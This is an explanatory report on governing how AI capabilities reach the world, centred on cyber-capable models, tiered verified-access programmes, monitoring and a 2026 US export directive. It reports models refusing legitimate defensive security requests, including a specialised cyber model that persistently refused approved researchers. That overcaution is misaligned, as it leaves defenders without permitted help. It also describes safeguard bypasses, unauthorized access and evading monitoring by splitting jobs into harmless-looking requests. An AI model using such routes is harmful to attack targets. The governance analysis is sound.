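# Four ways to govern how AI capabilities reach the world: access, sequencing, distribution and deployment context

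## What are the four families of measures?

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns capabilities, meaning the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. When a company has built a system with a capability that is both useful and dangerous, or expects to soon, someone has to decide how that capability reaches everyone else. The extreme options are a ban and an immediate worldwide release. The many measures in between fall roughly into four families.

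An *access restriction* limits who may use a capability or obtain what is needed to build it. *Sequencing* influences the order in which people develop or release technologies, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. *Distribution* determines who benefits from a technology, who bears its harms and who pays for the damage. *Deployment context* measures put conditions on the setting in which a system runs, which includes its purpose, users, permissions and connections, and the people who supervise it.

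### Dual use

A model that finds vulnerabilities in software can serve as an example. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never meant to allow, such as reading a hospital's patient records. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, describes the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One AI system working alone found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted.

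A hospital's security team can use this model to find and fix a vulnerability in the patient database, but an extortionist can use it to find the same vulnerability and break in. The capability is *dual-use* because finding the vulnerability can serve both protective and harmful ends.

People have defined "dual use" in slightly different ways. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, trace the problem from atomic energy after 1945 through biology in the late 1960s to information technology, and they set out two definitions. The European Commission's definition covers goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, which makes dual use a property of the item. A 2004 report of the US National Academy of Sciences described the dilemma in biology as the same technology being used by some people for human betterment and by others for bioterrorism,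 which makes dual use depend on the user. Some researchers at the University of Maryland used a still wider definition that included research that does harm by accident. Treating dual use as a property of the item leads naturally to a list of items to control, while treating it as dependent on the user leads to asking who has the technology and what they are doing with it.

The flaw-finding model fits the second definition better, because removing any component that would stop the extortionist would also disrupt the security team's work. More generally, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that whether an AI system mostly helps attackers or defenders depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and that the answer can differ between fields. They still think attackers have an advantage, because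 exploiting an existing hole usually takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. Bengio and colleagues add that operators of critical services hesitate to adopt AI security tools that no standard procedure has checked for quality, while attackers don't share that hesitation. In their view, the balance depends in part on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards.

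### Models, systems and open weights

An AI *model* is a trained program. Its behaviour comes from its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program performs well. An AI *system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful requests or a connection to the web. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains it.

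The distinction between models and systems matters because one model can sit inside many systems that carry different risks, as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out. Suppose a company builds the flaw-finding model into a code editor, where it reads the programmer's own files and prints warnings. A second company gives the same model a network connection and permission to run programs, so it can test a suspected flaw on a live server. A rule about the model would treat both products alike because they use the same weights, but a rule about systems could treat them differently.

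Developers also differ in how much of a model they hand over. Bengio and colleagues describe a range that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. In the middle are models that people reach through an app or a programming interface, including some that customers may train further on the developer's machines. At the far end, anyone may download the weights, sometimes with the training data and code. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor users and cut them off, which is the basis of *structured access*, where people use a model through a service the developer controls.

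An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can train the safeguards out of it and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. Nobody can recall it, because although a hosting site can take the files down, which stops many casual users, anyone who kept a copy still has it. The same freedom also brings benefits. A hospital can use an open-weight model to find flaws in its code without sending that code to another company, and researchers who could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can study and adapt one.

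### The four families applied to one model

Access restrictions reduce the number of people who have a capability without changing the capability itself. If the developer of the flaw-finding model keeps the weights to itself, it could limit the harm by offering the model only to security firms and the maintainers of widely used software, after checking who they are. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers had already limited certain products in cybersecurity and biology to vetted organisations. A government can restrict access at an earlier stage, for instance by blocking the sale of the chips that a rival would need to train a comparable model.

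The developer might instead plan to sell to everybody, but give the makers of browsers and operating systems access to the model three months early. After that, the extortionist can buy access like anyone else, but the makers have already closed many of the holes. This is sequencing, because it strengthens defences before attackers get access. A government that pays for better defensive tools before a dangerous capability appears is also using sequencing, on a larger scale. The general policy of delaying technologies that raise a risk and advancing those that lower it is called *differential technology development*.

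Neither measure does much for a small water utility that, unlike a bank, can't afford the subscription and has no engineer to fix the flaws the model finds. Distributive measures would include public money for the utility, a law that makes the developer compensate the victims of a break-in, or a fund that compensates them in the developer's place. Countries also start from unequal positions. Bengio and colleagues cite 2025 estimates that more than half of the working-age population uses AI tools in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies.

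Conditions on the deployment context take the users as given. The developer could let the model scan only code that the customer has shown to be its own, keep it in an isolated copy of the network, or require an engineer's approval before it tests a flaw on a running machine. Bengio and colleagues single out three features of the setting when they discuss loss of control, their term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back:

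- *criticality*, or how important the processes are that the system touches;
- *access*, or the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection;
- *permissions*, or what it has authority to do, such as executing code or moving money.

In this list, "access" means how far the system can reach into the world. Access restrictions instead limit people's use of the system, and a measure can tighten one kind of access without changing the other.

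### Three kinds of risk

The extortionist's break-in at the hospital is *misuse* because the user intends the harm. Suppose instead that the hospital's own security team runs the model, and it crashes the server that holds the patient records while testing a flaw. This is a *malfunction*, which many writers call an accident, because nobody intended harm and the system failed to do what its users wanted.

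For some years, discussion of AI risk was mostly limited to these two kinds. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both focus only on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails. They proposed a third kind, *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and circumstances that people act under. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, the railways helped turn a crisis into a general war without being misused or malfunctioning, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

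The flaw-finding model could have a similar effect. Two rival states each know that the other can now find holes in its networks faster. Each has a reason to break into the other's networks first, if only to see what is coming, and each will read the other's intrusion as preparation for an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect AI to sharpen this dilemma if it strengthens attack more than defence.

Incentives can also cause failures that look purely technical. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly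 thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would a company where jobs didn't depend on how smoothly the car drove.

One way to tell the kinds of risk apart is to ask what would have happened if one person had acted differently. There would have been no extortion without the extortionist, and the server might have stayed up if the engineer had been more careful. A structural risk would stay about the same, because anyone who took that person's place would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore look to regulation, legal liability and shared norms, which change the situation for everybody at once. They acknowledge that this is much harder between states, where no common authority exists to enforce the result.

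Bengio and colleagues also use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The third overlaps with structural risk but is not identical to it. It covers harm from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, and their chapters on it deal with jobs and human autonomy, whereas the leading example in Zwetsloot and Dafoe is nuclear deterrence. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, to mean large-scale harm from highly capable general-purpose models. "Structural" is therefore the safer word when discussing incentives and power.

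### A decomposition of expected harm

For misuse, simple arithmetic helps to keep the families apart. The expected harm over some period, say a year, is roughly

**expected harm = N × a × s × d × L**

where *N* is the number of people with access, *a* the share of them who attempt harm, *s* the chance that the setting lets an attempt through, *d* the chance that the target's defences fail at that date, and *L* the loss from each success.

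Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100,000 people can use the flaw-finding model and one in a thousand tries to break into somebody's network, for a total of 100 attempts. The developer's filters and monitoring stop four in five of them, so 20 get through. Half of the targets have an unrepaired hole, which leaves 10 successful break-ins. At $1 million each, the expected loss is $10 million. The table changes one factor at a time.

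| Measure | Factor that moves | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10 million |
| Access restriction: 1,000 users instead of 100,000 | *N* | $100,000 |
| Sequencing: defenders patch first, so defences fail in 10% of cases instead of 50% | *d* | $2 million |
| Deployment context: tighter permissions let 5% of attempts through instead of 20% | *s* | $2.5 million |
| Distribution: the developer compensates the victims | none at first | $10 million, which the developer now pays |

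In the last row, the loss is as large as before, but distribution determines who bears *L*, which changes what people are willing to spend on the other factors. Suppose the tighter permissions in the row above would cost the developer $3 million. They would spare the victims $7.5 million, so they are worth having from society's point of view, but a developer that pays for none of the damage has no financial reason to buy them. Once it bears more than 40% of the loss, the permissions save it more than they cost. Money for potential victims can also reduce *L* itself, for example by funding offline backups that let a hospital restore its records without paying a ransom.

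The formula is an aid to thought. Nobody can measure most of these quantities well, and adjusting one can change the others. Vetting is meant to lower both *N* and *a*, but if determined criminals steal a vetted firm's login, *a* rises among those who still have access, and the access row in the table is far too optimistic. Restricting access can also raise *d* by leaving some defenders without the model. An average is a poor guide to a small chance of an enormous loss. The formula also has no term for benefits, so a measure that stops the hospital from finding its own flaws appears to have no downside.

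It also gives the total harm, but for decisions about release the *marginal risk* is often more useful. This is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If the extortionist can download something nearly as good elsewhere, most of the $10 million in harm is possible with or without this model. Bengio and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from a low marginal risk, because a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

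For malfunctions, which involve no attempts, the number of times people run the system and its failure rate replace *N* and *a*. The rest of the chain is similar: whether the setting lets the failure do damage, whether something downstream catches it, and how much is lost if nothing does. Checking users for bad intentions doesn't change the failure rate, because models also fail for honest users, as when the model crashed the hospital's server. Structural risk has no term of its own but affects the others, as when competition leads a developer to shorten the defenders' three months or loosen permissions that customers find tiresome.

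### Limits of the sorting

This fourfold division is one way to sort measures, and it is not settled. Corsi and colleagues use six headings to explain what shifts AI towards attack or defence: raw capability, accessibility and control, adaptability, the manner of release and spread, safeguards, and social context. They have no heading for timing or for who pays, but they have one for adaptability, which is how easily someone can modify a system for a new purpose. Harris and colleagues start from the goals of governance, such as preventing hostile use, controlling access and promoting safe handling, and conclude that no single approach suits nuclear, biological and information technology alike.

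Some measures fit none of the four families well. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, for example, changes what the model can do before anyone deploys or uses it. Other measures fit two families. Early access for defenders restricts who may use the model and also puts protection ahead of attack. Requiring customers to carry insurance before they may use the flaw-finder limits access and also determines who pays for a break-in. In such cases the factors are a better guide than the family label, because a measure that changes two factors can fail on one and still work through the other.

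## How can access to a capability be restricted?

The number of people who can use a capability depends first on how much of the model the developer releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the release choices that developers made between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes not even news that the system exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
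| Staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface that other software can call | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, a multilingual model that over 1,000 researchers built |

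At the hosted, cloud and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses between opening the model to the public and *gating* it, which means selecting who may use it. Gating is easier to enforce on a hosted model, because the developer can cut a user off. With a downloadable model, the developer can't see whether an approved researcher sends the weights to a colleague. Solaiman therefore considers gated downloads unreliable, though still a barrier. Staged release can fail in a similar way. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

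Releasing a system more openly lets more outsiders audit and study it, but also makes its misuse harder to control. Tighter restrictions leave more decisions with a few wealthy companies.

A release level determines who is allowed to use a model, which can differ a lot from who is able to. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates permission from practical access, which also requires the resources to run the system, an interface people can use, and enough usefulness for their purpose. For example, a hospital may legally download a large open-weight model but have no machine that can run it. If the developer instead kept the weights private and offered the same model through a free chat window, far more people could use it, including extortionists who can't program.

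### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) argued for the middle of this range in *Structured Access*. A model's weights are information that anyone with the file can copy and inspect, but they are also a tool that people can be allowed to use in certain ways without having the file.

Shevlane thinks that sharing only part of the information doesn't work well for dual-use technology. A government can disclose how many warheads it has and keep other facts secret, but nobody can learn just enough from a set of instructions to do only the beneficial things. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate replies. The model was unusable as a chatbot without that code, but users who found a substitute online could generate all its replies, including the offensive ones.

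Structured access combines two sets of controls. *Use controls* limit who may use the system and for what, either through software (such as training a model to refuse some requests) or through procedure (such as vetting customers). *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the system or building their own version. Without them, a user could retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

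Most of the advantages of a hosted service come from the fact that every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can log requests, tie them to an account and look for suspicious patterns. It can close the account, or withdraw a capability from everybody if it turns out to be dangerous. It can also block only some uses. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed uses such as keyword extraction, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

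Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer enforce these controls. Shevlane reviews partial remedies, including licence keys, encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, and networks that stop working properly if anyone adjusts them. He calls this effort "an uphill struggle", but thinks some products will need it, such as self-driving cars, which can't depend on a constant connection to a server.

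Hosting also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't examine a model they don't hold, so Shevlane suggests that they send their analysis tools to the developer, which runs them and returns the results. Small laboratories may not be able to afford the infrastructure, so he proposes a shared platform that would host many developers' models.

### Why developers began to check the person

A hosted model that applies the same rules to everyone has to screen each request by its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a hospital's security team or an extortionist.

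Models handle this ambiguity badly. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Borges, Price and Levinson (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US collegiate competition in which students defend networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral words. They also refused more often when users stated that they had permission for the task. This is frustrating for defenders, but there is some reason to distrust such statements, because an extortionist can make them too. A model needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell a defender from an extortionist.

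One alternative is to judge a request without considering who sent it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the technical substance of a request on five dimensions: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This could remove many pointless refusals triggered by keywords, but it can't settle the hardest cases. A working *exploit* (code that uses a vulnerability to break in) has the same content whether the hospital's testers or the extortionist asked for it.

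### A tiered programme, step by step

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes safeguards for users who verify their identity. In April it added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Since August the programme has had two tiers, which carry the name Daybreak. On 6 October Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program. The two systems follow roughly the same steps, but Anthropic has published more detailed rules.

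Applicants first prove their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and attest that they have certain protections, such as a second login step after the password.

Applicants for higher tiers must provide more evidence. If a hospital wants its own *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, to use the model, it must name the team's lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide proof of its security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and of the team's skill, such as professional qualifications or a redacted test report. Approval covers only the organisation's own systems, so the organisation must apply again before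 using the model on a customer's behalf.

Approved users then get fewer blocks, depending on their tier.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | General models with relaxed filters, for finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches | Approved individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Specialised models that refuse less, for advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits and authorised attacks | Approved individuals and organisations |
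| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Also exploit development and *penetration testing*, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government |

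OpenAI uses two layers of protection, which differ between its tiers. Filters outside the model screen requests, and training makes the model itself refuse some of them. The Blue tier removes the filters, while the Red tier also supplies a model with weaker trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test on advanced requests, such as bypassing logins or building a chain of exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, completed 95.0%. Trained refusals therefore did nearly all the blocking for this kind of work. Because the test covers advanced tasks, it provides little evidence about routine defence.

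Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. In the Defense tier, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. In the Red Team tier, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) adds that this equals the completion rate with no safeguards. The Red Team tier still has real-time blocks for actions such as deploying ransomware, but for tasks like these Anthropic has to rely on vetting users and monitoring what they do.

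### Monitoring, and two ways around it

Both companies monitor approved users, but monitoring works less well under *zero data retention*, where the provider doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's answers. Customers have good reasons to want this. A hospital's requests, for example, may describe security flaws it hasn't fixed yet. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues find this weakness in existing refusal systems. Without records, nobody can go back and see that the requests were part of the same job.

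Anthropic requires data retention by default but exempts organisations that already have zero retention on its Fable or Mythos models. It relies more on initial vetting for those customers. Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which eligible companies would keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Third-party platforms cause a related problem, because when a hospital reaches a model through a cloud provider or a coding tool, the developer may know only the intermediary. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that in such cases OpenAI may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request, and that it may limit access. Anthropic requires customers to link their outside accounts to a verified one and doesn't offer its Specialized tier on third-party platforms. It also restricts the programme on Amazon's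 Bedrock service, which doesn't yet allow human review of what automated monitors flag.

The last step is to remove access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access, and can expel a customer for selling a service built on it without permission. If an organisation using Anthropic's API exceeds the user limit for one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces automatically lose access until it is back within the limit. Removal stops further use, but an extortionist keeps any exploit that the model has already written. Stolen logins need other rules because the thief looks like an approved user. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use a physical security key since 1 September, and Anthropic makes Defense customers replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days.

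### Selection by hand or automated verification

Anthropic and OpenAI started with different ideas about who should pass these checks. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later explained that these organisations secured the world's most critical software, and that Anthropic wanted to let them fix flaws before attackers got similar models.

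The same month, without naming Anthropic, OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, strong identity checks and as much automation as possible, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. However, it didn't fully apply this principle to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released first to a limited set of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

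Suppose 10,000 honest defenders and 50 criminals want the flaw-finding model. An automated check approves 95% of the defenders and 20% of the criminals, which admits 9,500 defenders and 10 criminals. A committee instead picks 200 of the defenders, all well-known organisations, and admits no criminals. The automated check admits 9,300 more defenders and 10 more criminals than the committee, so it is the better choice if an average criminal does less damage than 930 defenders prevent.

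That may well be true of a model that explains malware, but almost certainly not of one that can shut down a power grid. The balance also depends on which defenders the committee picks. If it picks people who maintain widely used browsers and operating systems, their repairs will protect many of the 9,800 it left out. But nobody on the list will fix a badly configured server at a small water utility.

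This reasoning supports easy checks for modest capabilities and strict ones for the most dangerous, and the companies have moved closer to this. Anthropic now admits individuals to its lowest tier after an identity check and aims to answer their applications within two days. The companies still disagree about the upper tiers, where an independent researcher can apply for OpenAI's Red tier but not for Anthropic's Red Team or Specialized access.

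There is little evidence on wrongly rejected applicants. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved within three hours. On OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant complained of being rejected despite passing the identity check, and someone replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals. Two anecdotes can't show which method makes more mistakes, but they illustrate why an automated check needs an appeals process, since a person with an unusual record may fail the check every time.

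Models also refuse requests from approved defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had built for security researchers, persistently refused their requests. The model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the internal test. Anthropic warns that its filters may block permitted work in every tier.

Wrongful access is harder to count, because a competent criminal has no reason to reveal it. Choosing partners by hand didn't prevent it in the best-known case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*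 (2026). If the claim is correct, choosing partners more carefully might not have prevented the access.

Automated identity checks can approve a criminal who has a genuine passport. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests models refuse, recommends opening some sensitive material to verified scientists under their institutions' oversight. It also warns that users may share logins or fake their credentials, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. Human reviewers can look for signs of intent in an applicant's past work, but they can't know what the applicant will do later.

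Careful review is slow and expensive. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but reviews have taken longer because of high demand. It sets no target for the Specialized tier. Review also burdens applicants. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. These requirements make it harder to pose as a security company, but they also exclude competent new firms.

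Some defenders are denied access for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. Anthropic considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both are sensible precautions against diversion, but the first can exclude a well-run hospital supplier because of the country it works in.

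Commercial interests complicate the choice further. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that the company had just expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms compete on what their tools can find, so a developer that picks its users also influences which of those firms win customers. The developer also profits from selling the restricted model. OpenAI has published its criteria, which would make favouritism easier to spot, but it still decides what they are.

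Developers can reach some of the excluded defenders by giving them a model's results without the model. Anthropic argues that direct access, where a user can steer the model, is much more dangerous than a finished product that returns only a patch or an alert. It has put Mythos 5 into its own code scanner and is working with security companies to build the model into theirs. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a similar partner programme. The water utility could then benefit from the model without applying to either developer. However, the product has to check that customers own the code they scan, because an extortionist could use a list of vulnerabilities in someone else's software even without an exploit.

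When a model is offered inside products, its developer still decides who may build them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers, suggests that an independent body could accredit security experts instead of the developer, and that access could expire once the holder has finished a particular repair. Shevlane would let governments or civil society bodies set the standards. He also doubts that unrestricted release would solve concentrated power. It would let everyone use a model as they liked but give them no say over how others used it, and he expects those with money, data and legal authority to benefit most from many AI tools. An outside body would address the complaint about developers' power more directly, though it would have to judge the same uncertain evidence about intent.

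## What happens when a government decides who gets access?

A government could be such an outside body. For nearly four weeks in June and July 2026, the US government decided who could use some of the most capable American models. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of them, then asked OpenAI to offer a third only to customers that officials had approved.

### The June executive order

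The Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone until models such as Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find exploitable flaws. In late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on the subject that it had been about to issue, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before other partners received it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

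The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which officials and the developer choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often described this as a review before public release. The public might therefore wait longer.

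One clause stops officials from using this part of the order to create mandatory licences. Another, standard in executive orders, means the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Officials also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, before the voluntary review existed. The two are the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group.

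Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national anywhere in the world use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

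### How using a model could count as an export

The letter relied on export control law, under which the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can do this without publishing a rule, by sending one company a private "is informed" letter stating that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

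US export law can apply to transfers within the United States. If a hospital in Texas gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, called a *deemed export*, because the engineer could take the technology home. Giving the code to a US citizen or permanent resident is not a deemed export.

Whether using a model also counts is much less clear. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, wrote that potential access to technology isn't a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct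 source code from it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, adds that BIS concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

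The government's best reply may be that access to a model allows *distillation*, in which someone collects the model's answers in bulk and uses them to train another model. This can transfer some of the model's capability without revealing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raised another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and didn't identify any such answers or items.

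The letter's scope was also a poor match for one of the rules it cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' offensive abilities supports concern about those users, but finds no precedent for turning that concern into a worldwide licence requirement. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers.

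### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice. Email addresses, payment cards and internet connections don't reveal citizenship, though a connection shows, at most, roughly where someone is. The directive allowed an American travelling in Paris to use Fable 5, but not a Canadian nurse in Texas.

Intermediaries complicate nationality checks as well as vetting, because Anthropic may not know who is using its model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control access through internal tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed nationality checks at thousands of customers.

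Even a good check might not have been enough. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 40 million of them are foreign persons. A check that wrongly admits one foreign person in a thousand would admit 40,000, and giving each of them access could be an unlicensed export. A developer that can't tolerate any such mistakes and has no perfect check has to exclude everyone.

Nationality is also a crude guide to who is dangerous. The directive denied the model to a German who maintains a widely used browser but would have let an American extortionist use it. The directive makes more sense as a way to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, but their agents can use stolen accounts or American intermediaries. Export law relies heavily on nationality because Congress designed it to stop technology from crossing borders.

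### Was the bypass serious enough?

The government had reason to worry about the capabilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. If a bypass unlocked these abilities in Fable 5, anyone who knew the bypass could have used them once the model was public. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic for spreading alarm about Mythos but agreed that the model had advanced cyber capabilities.

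In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case for acting first and settling the technical questions later. Acting first is reasonable when delay could do much more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic can switch a model back on, but nobody can take back an exploit once an attacker has it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, working only in particular circumstances. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. A *universal* bypass would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had found none in thousands of hours of testing the safeguards before launch. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass, so it argued that recalling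 models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the marginal risk was small. However, a method that found only minor flaws in a demonstration might still be able to find serious ones. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in concluding that the risk was small.

The government's reasoning is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the directive rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before Commerce sent the letter. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual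 basis for the government's action.

Because officials explained so little, people also speculated about their motives. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect the government was singling the company out. Officials could have settled the question by publicly explaining the threat and whether it also applied to other companies' models.

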